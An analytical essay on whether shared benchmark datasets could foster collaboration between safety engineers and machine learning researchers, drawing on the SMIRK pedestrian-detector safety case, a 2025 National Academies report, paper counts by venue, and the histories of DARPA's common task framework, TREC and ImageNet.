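# Shared benchmark datasets as a way to get safety engineers and machine learning researchers to work together

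## How safety engineering and machine learning differ as research communities

Safety engineers identify how a system could cause harm and design it so that the remaining risk is tolerable. Machine learning researchers build programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out the rules. Both groups now work on the same cars, aircraft and medical devices, but they use different methods, publish in different places and accept different kinds of evidence. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, presents this division as its most important finding and lists benchmark datasets among the things researchers need to overcome it.

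A safety engineer and a machine learning researcher can each spend a year on a program that detects pedestrians in images from a car's forward camera, and each finish with a result that is of little use to the other.

### The safety engineer starts from hazards

For the safety engineer, the detector is one part of a safety-critical system, meaning an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In the simplest form, one multiplies the two:

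risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

Safety engineers measure risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, which puts a rare, catastrophic reactor meltdown on the same scale as a common, less severe car crash. No machine has zero risk, so engineers aim to get below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. The National Academies committee points out that the same aircraft has one tolerable risk in airline service and another in military service. The approach has a strong record, and the committee cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

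In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues took a pedestrian detector through the whole process and published the result. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network classifies the object as a pedestrian or not from the camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that look unlike the training images.

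The team began with a workshop on what could go wrong and identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team then derived written requirements with thresholds from these hazards. The detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 percent, may miss no more than 7 percent of them within 50 metres, and may raise at most one false alarm per thousand images. Another requirement covers runs of five consecutive frames, because at ten frames a second, one missed frame matters far less than several in a row.

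They also wrote down the operational domain, the conditions that developers intend a system to handle and have trained and tested it for. SMIRK's covers only a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. The team generated images to match only after defining this domain. They kept three of the eight simulated human figures, including the only child, out of all development work, and engineers who had not helped build the model ran the final tests on those three.

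The end product is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that prescribes 34 separate documents. The method's handbook, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), gives an example of the detailed requirements such an argument rests on: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.

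### The machine learning researcher starts from a dataset

A machine learning researcher would more likely begin by downloading a benchmark dataset, a published dataset with a defined task and a scoring rule for comparing methods. For pedestrians, a common choice is CityPersons, a collection of street images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) reports that CityPersons has roughly 31,000 marked pedestrians, with 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,575 for testing. The learning algorithm uses the training images to set the model's internal numbers. The researcher keeps the test images out of training and uses them only to measure the result.

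A detector assigns a confidence to every box it draws, and the researcher can lower the cut-off to miss fewer people, but this produces more false alarms. The usual measure, the log-average miss rate, averages the share of pedestrians missed at cut-offs that produce between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. If a new method has a lower rate than earlier ones, the researcher has a publishable result.

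Miss rate is a good way to compare detection methods, but it depends on which pedestrians are counted. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) notes that most researchers compute it on a "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, which leaves out anyone less than 65 percent visible. The detectors it lists miss between 8.8 and 11.0 percent of pedestrians in that subset, but around half (46.6 to 53.3 percent) of those left out. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is briefly in the excluded group, and safety engineers in any hazard workshop for city driving would put that pedestrian near the top of their list.

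False alarms have the same problem. The strictest setting in the average allows one false alarm per hundred images, or one every ten seconds for a camera running at ten frames a second. SMIRK's requirement is ten times stricter, so the benchmark's average excludes the cut-offs that would interest SMIRK's engineers.

### Why the two results do not fit together

A better score would help but would not fully fix this, because safety engineering relies on specification. A conventional component has written requirements, and an assessor can trace each one to a piece of the design and to a test. The National Academies committee observes that the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. SMIRK's pedestrian network has about 7.5 million parameters, and no one can point to the ones that implement the requirement "shall identify children".

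*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of some 300 papers from both fields, notes that a model may not learn what its designer wanted. It also cites an analysis of automotive safety practice in which about 40 percent of the software safety methods did not apply to machine learning at all.

*PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, takes an example from ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. A detector ignores a skateboarder because the pedestrians in its training data all moved at walking pace. An inspector would find no faulty line of code, because the training examples served as the specification and they left out skateboarders.

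The usual workaround is to write requirements for the data. Borg and colleagues did this with a table that links their safety requirements to properties the images must have. This restores some traceability, but engineers can trace a requirement only as far as the dataset, and the model itself is still opaque.

A second difficulty, which the SMIRK tests show, is that a model's errors are not the same as a system's hazards. On the final test images within 80 metres, the pedestrian network alone produced 330 false alarms, but roughly half of these were detections of real children, mostly far away and a few pixels tall. The scoring rule counted them as errors because the network's bounding boxes overlapped too little with the true ones, even though braking would have been correct. Collisions also happened without detection errors. In each of 25 simulated encounters, the network detected the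 pedestrian in the first possible frame, but the car still hit two pedestrians, who had started only 15 and 20 metres ahead.

Safety engineers and machine learning researchers can even reach different answers about which model is better. With the anomaly detector switched on, SMIRK's false alarms within 80 metres fell from 0.21 to 0.015 percent of images, but missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 percent. On a benchmark, whether that counts as progress would depend on the formula used to average the results. Borg and colleagues instead checked the results against their written thresholds, and found that the system failed the false-alarm requirement without the anomaly detector but met every requirement with it.

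The safety side has a weakness here too. The team took the 93 percent threshold from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked by testing that it sufficed for SMIRK, rather than calculating it from a tolerable risk. The safety case is therefore explicit about what the detector must achieve, but the link between the risk society accepts and the 93 percent threshold rests on precedent and judgement.

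Finally, a test score is a prediction, and it comes with a condition. The researcher counts the share of wrong answers on the held-out examples and takes it as an estimate of the error on future ones. This works if future examples come from the same source as the old. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Mohseni and colleagues write it as

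p_S(x, y) ≠ p_T(x, y)

where x is the input, y is the correct label, and p_S and p_T are the probabilities of meeting that pair in training and afterwards. New weather or lighting is enough to cause it.

A detector's error rate can rise sharply on a new dataset. *CityPersons* (2017), which introduced the dataset of the same name, reports results for a detector trained on Caltech, an older dataset filmed in Los Angeles. The detector missed 10.27 percent of pedestrians in Caltech's test images and 46.91 percent in those from CityPersons. Its score on Caltech was nearly worthless for predicting its score on CityPersons, even though both datasets show more or less ordinary daytime street scenes.

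Newer detectors still have the problem. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) reports sharp drops in performance between datasets, even when the comparison covers only the object types that both datasets label. Training on a large dataset does not fix it either. In the infrared pedestrian tests of *Descriptor* (2026), models trained on one of the largest datasets did poorly on the others. A safety engineer has to argue about a stated environment and will want to know which environment a score is for, but benchmark papers often give only the name of the dataset.

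### 97 percent against one in a billion

The National Academies committee illustrates the gap between the fields with two figures, though they measure different things. The best vision program correctly classifies 97.0 percent of images on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The 97.0 percent reported in *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) is the share of images for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The network's single best guess was right for 84.3 percent of images, which is the more relevant figure for an emergency brake because the brake must act on one guess.

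The committee gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹. In civil aviation, where the number is most familiar, it is a rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour. If the committee means it in that sense, its figure is measured over time, while the other is measured over pictures.

Converting an error rate per image into a failure rate per hour requires information that ImageNet does not measure. SMIRK's camera takes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 3 percent would produce about 1,080 errors an hour. If every error killed someone, the detector would need an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the gap would be far wider than the committee's comparison suggests. Hardly any errors would kill someone, because most frames show nobody in danger, the next frame offers another chance to detect a person, and the driver can brake. But a detector that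 misses a half-hidden person in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next, so one cannot simply multiply the probabilities. The conversion depends on the road, the car and the driver, and getting enough test data to confirm such a low rate is a separate problem.

The committee's practical conclusion would still hold for any plausible choice of units. It argues that existing learning methods cannot close the gap alone, so engineers have to build systems that meet the target out of components that do not. For instance, they can add radar and lidar, or have the detector output an uncertainty estimate so that the car can slow down.

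### A count of papers, venue by venue

In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (2021), Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada tried to measure how separate the two communities are in practice by counting papers. These safety and software researchers suspected that people were rushing to put machine learning into safety-critical systems without examining whether it was safe there. They chose 16 conferences and journals in safety, software engineering and machine learning, and searched the titles from 2015 to 2020 for words from both fields. After reading the results, they kept 140 relevant papers and sorted them by subject, placing a few under two headings.

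| Where the papers appeared | Machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems | Safety of systems that contain machine learning | Machine learning as a tool for safety analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety venues | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering venues | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning venues | 23 | 19 | 11 |

The columns add up to slightly more than the paper's overall totals (38, 36 and 74), so a difference of two or three papers isn't meaningful, but the broad pattern is clear enough. Safety researchers mostly used machine learning as a tool, for example to find patterns in accident data, and wrote much less about whether a learned component is safe. Machine learning researchers tended to build things.

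The evidence only partly supported this suspicion. The 16 venues had published about as many papers on the safety of learned components as on putting such components into systems, largely because of a rise in 2020, and Askarpour and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis would have been true only before that year. They then checked two transport conferences, where authors may take the importance of safety for granted and leave the word out of their titles. Both had far fewer papers on safety than on integration. The IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium had published none on the safety of learned components in six years, and the other conference only a couple.

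The table does not fully support some of their conclusions. They write that the machine learning community tends to ignore how its methods affect safety, yet machine learning venues published 19 papers on that subject and safety venues published 15. Their claim is fairer when the 19 papers are compared with the thousands that the big machine learning conferences publish each year, but the review does not make that comparison.

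The search also picked up some papers that have nothing to do with physical safety. Two of the machine learning papers in the first column are about "safe screening rules" for regression, where "safe" means that a shortcut never discards a variable the final answer needs. The error is small, but it shows that the two fields use the word differently.

The review stops in 2020, and it classifies papers by subject and venue, not by who wrote them. A safety engineer who published at a machine learning conference would count in the bottom row. The review therefore shows where each kind of work appeared but gives little information about how often members of the two communities worked together. The National Academies committee judges that there is "minimal interaction" between them, but it doesn't provide a count.

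## The proposal for common datasets and the groups that would use them

The request for common datasets in the National Academies' October 2025 report is fewer than 200 words long and is mostly about speeding up research. The committee barely argues for the separate claim that shared data would get safety engineers and machine learning researchers to work together.

### What the committee asked for

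George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee. The National Academies list eleven members, nine from universities and one each from IBM and Microsoft. One of the academics resigned in July 2024. The committee consulted safety professionals and researchers in industry, but none of its members worked for a regulator, a carmaker or an airline, which are the kinds of organisations that hold data the proposal needs.

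Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, paid for the study. Outside experts reviewed a draft, and the report is the National Academies' official position on the committee's questions. A consensus report states what a group of experts could agree on, so it is good evidence of expert opinion but weaker evidence that a proposal would work.

The National Academies committee considered machine learning only in physical systems, such as automated vehicles, robots in health care and the power grid. It did not focus on chatbots and other pure software, and it left out the wider debate about "AI safety", which includes privacy, fairness and economic harm. It also left out cybersecurity and the role of the human driver, pilot or bystander, because it thought each deserved its own study. Its account of the field stops at the end of 2024.

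Within those limits, the committee found that putting learned components into physical systems safely "requires a new engineering discipline". Two members explained why at a webinar, as Frueh (2025) reports in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Pappas said that safety engineers restrict the conditions in which a system operates until it is safe enough, whereas machine learning researchers want a model that works in every environment. SMIRK is an extreme example of the safety engineers' approach, since it is restricted to a single rural road in clear daylight.

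The National Academies committee then lists ten research gaps, and Research Gap 2 is the lack of benchmark datasets. It writes that researchers need "multiple benchmark data sets and learning tasks", and that the few public datasets in existence cover very few safety-critical applications. Each new one should divide its task into scenarios, meaning described classes of operating situations, and state how severe the harm could be in each. The committee wants datasets for five kinds of learned component:

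- supervised components, which learn from labelled examples, as a pedestrian detector does
- novelty detectors, which flag unfamiliar inputs, as SMIRK's anomaly detector does
- operational-domain detectors, which check whether the system is still in the conditions it was built for
- reinforcement learning controllers, which learn by trial and error how to steer or move a machine
- user models, which estimate what the person using the system knows and believes about it

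The committee asks for user models even though it decided to leave the human role to another study. It also doesn't say who would build the datasets or what they would cost, and it cites no study of whether they would help. Its one example is ImageNet, which it credits with spurring computer vision researchers to develop deep learning.

### Faster research and joint work

ImageNet supports the claim that a good dataset can speed up research. But the researchers in the committee's example all belonged to one community that already shared methods, conferences and standards for good results, so the example gives little reason to expect that a dataset would bring two different communities together.

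Joint work differs from shared use in that it requires members of both communities to build, analyse or publish something together. A dataset could have thousands of users from both fields and produce no joint work, because the two groups can download the same files for years without meeting.

The National Academies committee calls its chapter on research gaps "A Research Agenda to Bridge Machine Learning and Safety Engineering", and its introduction says the two communities should pursue the challenges in that chapter jointly. Datasets are among those challenges, so the committee presumably wants both communities to build them. It comes close to claiming that the finished datasets would bring the communities together, but doesn't quite say so.

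Machine learning researchers mostly attend three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. To bring them together with safety engineers, the National Academies committee wants "bridge" meetings between these researchers and each industry's specialist conferences. It says this has begun at three meetings: Learning for Dynamics and Control, the Conference on Robot Learning, and a conference on the security and trustworthiness of machine learning. It also wants graduate courses that combine machine learning with systems safety, retraining for working engineers, and better technical knowledge among regulators.

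The committee's model for joining two fields is an earlier funding effort. Around 2000, US government advisers urged agencies to support research that combined computing with physical engineering. The National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and other agencies ran programmes on what became known as cyber-physical systems. The committee credits these programmes with a profound effect on health care, transport, farming and manufacturing, and calls for a similar effort on artificial intelligence in physical machines.

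The chapter on the engineering process doesn't discuss datasets as a way to bring the two groups together, but it does contain a reason for caution. The National Academies committee wants the team that tests a system to be separate from the teams that specify and build it, and to collect its own data under its own requirements. It also suggests that several teams write requirements independently, because agreement between them would be a sign that the requirements are sound. If everyone starts from one public dataset, this check disappears, and every team would share any gap in the dataset, such as the missing skateboarders in the ISO 21448 example.

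### How shared data might lead to joint work

The argument for the stronger claim runs roughly as follows. Suppose safety engineers hold a hazard workshop on city driving and decide that a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is one of the worst cases. They write down how early a detector must find the pedestrian and how often it may fail. With help from machine learning researchers, they collect and label images of the scenario and write a scoring rule that checks these requirements. Any machine learning researcher can then work on a real safety problem and publish the result without running a hazard workshop. Safety engineers can look at the images and go through the failures scenario by scenario without training a network. Because getting started takes less work, more people from both fields take part. They argue over the same failures, and some begin to work together.

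Each part of this rests on an assumption, and some of the assumptions are much safer than others.

The scoring rule has to capture what the safety engineers meant. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues doubt that a score for a single component can do this. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, their report on an April 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, they call a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction because safety is a property of the whole system. They would instead measure a component's performance against requirements derived from the safety of the system, but they say engineers still need a systematic way to derive those requirements.

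An image benchmark would have counted SMIRK's two collisions as successes, because the network had detected both pedestrians. Safety engineers could reduce this problem by publishing, alongside the data, how they derived the thresholds from the hazards, so that users could at least see which hazards the score leaves out.

Machine learning researchers also have to want to work on the task. The committee says their culture looks for general-purpose solutions that work across many environments, while a dataset tied to one operational domain rewards narrower solutions. But the papers that Askarpour and colleagues counted show that some machine learning researchers were already interested in safety before anyone offered them the kind of dataset the committee describes. It is unclear whether a task with a severity rating and a risk target would attract many more.

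It is less clear whether safety engineers could use the published results as evidence. The National Academies committee distinguishes evaluating a learning algorithm from evaluating a complete system where people will use it, and finds that methods for the latter are far less developed. A benchmark score mostly concerns the algorithm. The committee also contrasts benchmarks, which researchers use to compare models, with safety metrics, which engineers use to measure or control a specific outcome in operation.

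A further obstacle is that public test images no longer provide an independent test of a model once its developer has tuned it against them. Public scores could still help an engineer choose between two methods or see where a method fails. But to argue that a particular car is acceptably safe, the engineer would need test data that the developers had never seen, drawn from that car's own operational domain.

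The assumption about cost is the easiest to accept. Collecting and labelling street images is slow, and a published dataset lets everyone except its builders skip it. For a safety dataset, however, the builders also have to analyse hazards and rate their severity. The paperwork behind SMIRK's safety case suggests that this takes a lot of work, which somebody else has to pay for if costs are to stay low for users.

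The most doubtful assumption is that people who use the same data will start to work together. A dataset is easy to use because it includes the safety requirement with the images, so a machine learning researcher doesn't have to ask a safety engineer what the requirement means. If the dataset presents the requirement clearly, the two may have less reason to talk than before.

Safety engineers and machine learning researchers would have more reason to talk while building the dataset than while using it. Machine learning researchers usually don't know which scenarios are dangerous, and safety engineers usually don't know how a scoring rule will affect what an algorithm learns. If this reasoning is right, joint work should appear mainly among the people who build a dataset, while those who download it should mostly use the same data without working together.

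### What others have asked for

The National Academies committee's chapter on deployment asks for testbeds as well as shared datasets. Testbeds are places or simulators where a complete system has to perform. The committee suggests something like a driving test for self-driving cars, in which a car must demonstrate a set of skills to a qualified observer in different light and weather. United Nations rules already require systems that keep a car in its lane to pass a standard set of scenarios to get approval.

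The committee would hold such tests at sites like Mcity, a mock town at the University of Michigan, and at the federal test sites for drones. No test site can reproduce every combination of road, weather and traffic, so the committee also wants detailed simulations, which it would check against results from the physical sites. A technical committee would keep changing the scenarios so that manufacturers could not design a system just to pass. This would deal with the tuning problem better than a fixed public dataset can, and it would test the whole system, but it would be much less accessible to a doctoral student with only a laptop.

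In their executive summary, Troubitsyna and colleagues ask the safety and machine learning communities to pool their efforts on methods and tools. Their group, which included engineers and researchers from aviation, the car industry, machine learning and safety, considered metrics the most pressing problem. It wanted metrics for learned components that lawmakers could write into regulations and different industries could agree on.

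The group observed that companies tend to treat their training data as a competitive advantage, which makes it harder for outsiders to evaluate their models. It also found that companies describe operational domains inconsistently. This inconsistency would limit a shared dataset even if every company were willing to share its data, because an engineer can't tell whether another firm's data fits a product if the two firms describe "urban daytime driving" differently.

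Participants in a Dagstuhl seminar two months earlier came closer to asking for common data. *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Mobility*, by Deshmukh, Könighofer and colleagues, reports on the seminar, which brought together researchers in formal methods, cyber-physical systems and artificial intelligence. One working group proposed a framework for tracking and reusing the materials that go into a safety argument: specifications, evidence from earlier arguments, scenarios, models of the operating environment and raw datasets. The proposal is broader than a benchmark because it would preserve the reasoning as well as the recordings, but it has no common task or score. The group did not specify whether companies would share the materials with each other or only reuse their own.

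Other participants recommended open-source reference implementations, complete working systems that anyone can inspect and modify, to encourage collaboration. Another group pointed to Verilog, a language hardware engineers use to describe circuits. Because nearly everyone uses it, companies can build tools for the whole industry and agree on the technology they will share before they compete. A common language for requirements would directly address the difficulty of translating them, whereas a dataset addresses it one task at a time.

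SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) attributes the problem to poor understanding of large AI-based systems and a lack of methods for establishing that they are safe. It warns that industry will lose markets as a result. The New Lines Institute (2026), a US think tank, wants the federal government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. It also wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set up working groups on how to evaluate such systems in safety-critical uses.

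The think tank's proposal has a budget and a responsible agency, while Research Gap 2 has neither. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on one family of techniques. With a benchmark dataset, funders could see whether neuro-symbolic systems or ordinary neural networks did better on the same task before committing the money.

### Who would use the datasets

The groups that would have to take part want different things from a dataset. The committee names most of them and many of the places where they meet or make decisions, but it says much less about their incentives. The entries below on what each group would gain and what would discourage it are therefore partly inferences from how the group works. Formal verification, in the third row, means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

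| Group | What it could contribute | What it would gain | Where it publishes or decides | What discourages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | Learning methods, trained models, scoring code | A new problem with a publishable result | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | A narrow operational domain earns less credit than a general method |
| Safety engineers | Hazards, scenarios, severity ratings, thresholds | Examples of how learned components fail | Safety cases, standards committees, safety conferences | A public score is weak evidence about their own product |
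| Formal verification researchers | Precisely stated properties, proofs, counterexamples | Realistic networks on which to try their tools | Computer Aided Verification and similar conferences | Their methods can't yet handle the largest vision networks |
| Control and robotics researchers | Simulators, controllers, recordings of machines in motion | Fair comparisons between learned controllers | Conference on Robot Learning, Learning for Dynamics and Control | A fixed recording can't react to what a new controller does |
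| Human-factors researchers | Studies of how people use and misread machines | Larger samples of real behaviour | Human-factors and human–computer interaction venues | Data goes out of date when the machine changes, and participants have privacy rights |
| Regulators and standards bodies | Limits on tolerable risk, official test scenarios | Common tests to cite in rules | Aviation, road and medical-device agencies; international standards committees | Slow procedures, and the danger that firms design for a known test |
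| Operators and manufacturers who own data | Recordings from real use, accident and near-miss records | Outside help with their hardest cases | Internal safety reviews and contracts | Loss of competitive advantage, legal exposure, privacy |

A dataset that suits one group can shut out another, such as formal verification researchers. The National Academies committee notes that they test their tools on small image collections such as MNIST (handwritten digits), and that their methods only handle systems orders of magnitude smaller than current vision systems. A realistic street dataset would be useful to detector designers but, for now, mostly unusable for verification researchers. Troubitsyna and colleagues report similar doubts about proofs for large networks, but they also report successful experiments on the components that make decisions and plan a path. They suggest that formal models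 could help researchers assess the quality of datasets and generate synthetic data. Verification researchers might therefore contribute more by helping to build a large dataset than by using it.

Control and robotics researchers can't rely on recorded data alone, because a controller's actions change what happens next. If a recorded car braked at a crossing and a new controller would have swerved, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after the swerve. These researchers need a simulator or a test track, or at least a dataset that comes with one. The committee acknowledges that collecting data for such controllers safely may require special test ranges or high-fidelity simulations.

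Human-factors data has a related problem. The committee describes studies in which a hidden person operates the system while volunteers say what they are thinking, and researchers then label the recordings with guesses about what each volunteer understood. Developers build an early version from this data, and people's use of that version produces the next round of data. A benchmark usually stays fixed so that scores can be compared across years, but people's beliefs about a machine change when the machine does. Drivers' misunderstandings recorded in 2026 might differ from those of people driving a 2028 car.

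Regulators can help bring results obtained on a dataset into a standard, a certification process or a deployed system. When they could do this varies by industry. According to the National Academies committee, the US aviation regulator usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the road-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. An aviation dataset could therefore influence a design from the start, while a dataset for cars would more likely be used to check a design late in development.

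Standards committees are slowly beginning to address machine learning. One international committee published a technical report on artificial intelligence in safety functions in early 2024, and at the time of the National Academies study a joint group was still drafting the requirements to follow it. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning, and in those industries even an excellent benchmark result would not lead to immediate use. At the seminar that Deshmukh and colleagues describe, Thierry Lecomte of Clearsy, a French company that builds safety-critical rail systems, said that AI is currently not recommended for the most critical railway functions. He expected the results of several French projects on autonomous trains to inform the standards. If he is right, railways will adopt AI through trials of whole trains, and a dataset would help mainly by improving the components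 used in those trials.

The owners of the data are probably the hardest group to recruit. Outside researchers can't easily reproduce their recordings of real use, and their near-miss records show where systems almost failed. They also have the most to lose from sharing, because a competitor could train on the recordings and a lawyer could use the near misses in court. Christof Budnik of Siemens told the same seminar that companies concerned with quality need a competitive edge in verifying and measuring AI safety. A firm with that view has a reason to keep its evaluation data private as well as its training data.

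The committee wants regulation that would require companies to report crashes and near misses to an independent body, as already happens in civil aviation, but it only encourages more openness about training data. Incident reports would describe what went wrong, but they wouldn't necessarily include the hours of ordinary sensor recordings that a researcher needs to train and test a detector.

The rewards of building a shared dataset don't match the effort each group would put in. Machine learning researchers would gain publications fairly quickly while mostly contributing methods and code, which they already share freely. The scarce contributions are severity ratings, which require safety engineers, and recordings from real use, which belong to operators. Neither safety engineers nor operators gain much from an academic publication, and calling for more datasets doesn't change that, so whoever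 builds one will probably have to pay for the engineers' time and negotiate with the operators for access.

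## How a shared benchmark coordinates separate research groups

A shared dataset needs a funder and a reason for rival groups to accept it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, provided both in 1986, when it began a speech recognition programme that set every team the same task on the same recordings. Researchers now call this arrangement the common task framework. It consists of a public dataset, a fixed task and metric, and a referee who scores entries on data the entrants have not seen.

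The framework has a good record of coordinating groups that compete within one field, but there is much less evidence that it can bring together two fields with different aims.

### How the common task framework works

The organisers first define the task. According to lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2020), DARPA's organisers began by writing a detailed task definition and evaluation plan in consultation with researchers, and publishing both. In speech recognition, the task might be to transcribe recorded sentences, and the score might be the share of words a program gets wrong. Because the rules are public from the start, a team can't choose the most flattering measure after seeing its results.

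The organisers, or someone they pay, then collect and label the data. This spares small groups the cost and stops teams from relying on examples that happen to suit their methods. Using the same data also makes the groups' results comparable. *Datasets*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, points out that scores change even when researchers try very carefully to collect a second dataset in the same way, so groups that each gather their own data can't tell whose method is better.

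Teams in DARPA's programmes received training data, a "development test" set for checking their progress, and scoring software. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote and maintained the software. Researchers at two laboratories who had never met could then be sure that a 10 percent error rate meant the same thing at both.

The organisers hold back the final test data, which guards against luck as well as dishonesty. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained the same neural network 1,000 times to fit a simple wavy curve, changing only the random numbers it started from. The training data covered the curve between 20 and 40 on the horizontal axis, and the network had to predict it from 0 to 50. All the versions fitted the training data about equally well. Over the full range, their root-mean-square error, a measure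 of the typical size of the prediction error, ran from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. A researcher who could see the test data might keep retraining and publish the 29, less than half the average, without having improved the method.

A referee runs the final test on secret data, but the secrecy only helps if entrants can't learn too much about the data from repeated attempts. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict film ratings, received 44,014 submissions between 2006 and 2009. Netflix held back about three million ratings, used half of them for a running leaderboard and saved the other half for choosing the winner.

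The contest also showed that releasing data can be risky for its owner. Two researchers identified some of the subscribers by matching their ratings with public ones on another website. Lawsuits followed, and Netflix cancelled a second contest.

Finally, the teams compare results at a workshop. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) explains that DARPA's participants had to reveal their methods to the sponsor and to one another when they saw the scores. A losing team could learn what the winners had done and build on it in the next round.

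The groups therefore don't have to trust each other as long as they trust the referee. They also don't have to agree on why the task matters, which makes the framework attractive for fields with different aims. Some researchers still disliked the framework, complaining that it was "like being in first grade again", according to the University of Pennsylvania slides.

### Speech recognition and text retrieval

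DARPA needed the framework because speech recognition had a credibility problem. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had accused researchers of attracting money through "glamour" and "deceit", and US funding had largely stopped. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) give Fred Jelinek of IBM much of the credit for the framework.

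Wayne enlisted NIST to create and maintain the shared speech data. One early dataset was TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released as a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, each reading ten sentences, and its makers divided it into training and test parts. Wayne judged the programme by the teams' scores on such datasets. Church recalls that researchers who at first objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour.

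Many researchers credit Wayne's programme with the rapid progress that followed, but it had other advantages. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, also mentions strong multi-year funding, larger and more varied data, and faster computers in its summary of an article Wayne co-wrote. No one ran a comparable programme without the common task, so it is hard to say how much the framework contributed.

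Impartial scoring also can't correct for what the data leave out. TIMIT's speakers were mostly employees of Texas Instruments, 70 percent were men, and 578 of the 630 were white. A program could score well on TIMIT and still do badly with other speakers, and early speech recognition systems did have significant demographic and racial biases.

Text retrieval, the science behind search engines, had shared datasets long before it had a regular common task. In the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon built the Cranfield collection from 1,400 abstracts of aerospace engineering articles and 200 queries. Other groups built more collections over the next two decades. According to Soboroff's NIST slides, *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, each collection had its own quirks and errors, and none had more than about 10,000 documents because larger ones cost too much to obtain, label and process.

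Around 1990, DARPA asked NIST for a collection of about a million documents. Labelling them all was impractical because, at 30 seconds a document, one person would need about four years of full-time work for a single query. In 1992, NIST started an open workshop series, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Each participating group ran its program on the queries, and assessors labelled only the documents that the programs had ranked highest. The participants then examined the quality of the dataset, and NIST used their findings to improve the next one.

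A safety dataset couldn't rely only on combining detectors' outputs, because a half-hidden pedestrian that every detector misses would also be missing from the combined output. Someone would have to think of that hazard first for the dataset to include it.

NIST later commissioned RTI International, a research institute, to study TREC's economic value. The results appeared in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). According to NIST's *Supporting Statement* (2009), RTI planned to survey engineers and scientists working on text retrieval in companies and universities. The study found that every dollar NIST and its partners invested brought these researchers at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits, according to a NIST presentation that quotes it.

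The people surveyed had received free data and scoring, and the agency that commissioned the study also ran the programme, so the ratio is better evidence that researchers valued TREC than it is of the programme's exact return. The ratio also includes only benefits to text retrieval researchers, so it doesn't show whether TREC helped them work with anyone else.

In *Information about Information*, Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) estimate the public support at about $29 million over two decades, or roughly $1.5 million a year. A safety dataset would have the added cost of hazard analysis.

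### ImageNet

ImageNet, the National Academies committee's only example, is a later use of the same idea. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched the web for matching pictures. About 49,000 online workers in 167 countries then checked the labels. From 2010 to 2017, a yearly competition used a part of the collection with 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds. Researchers usually mean this part when they say "ImageNet".

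Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar later checked how well the scores held up by collecting new test images with the original procedure and running many existing models on them. *Datasets* reports that every model did worse, by about five years' worth of progress, but that models which had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. The ranking was therefore more reliable than the scores.

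### Cooperation without shared aims

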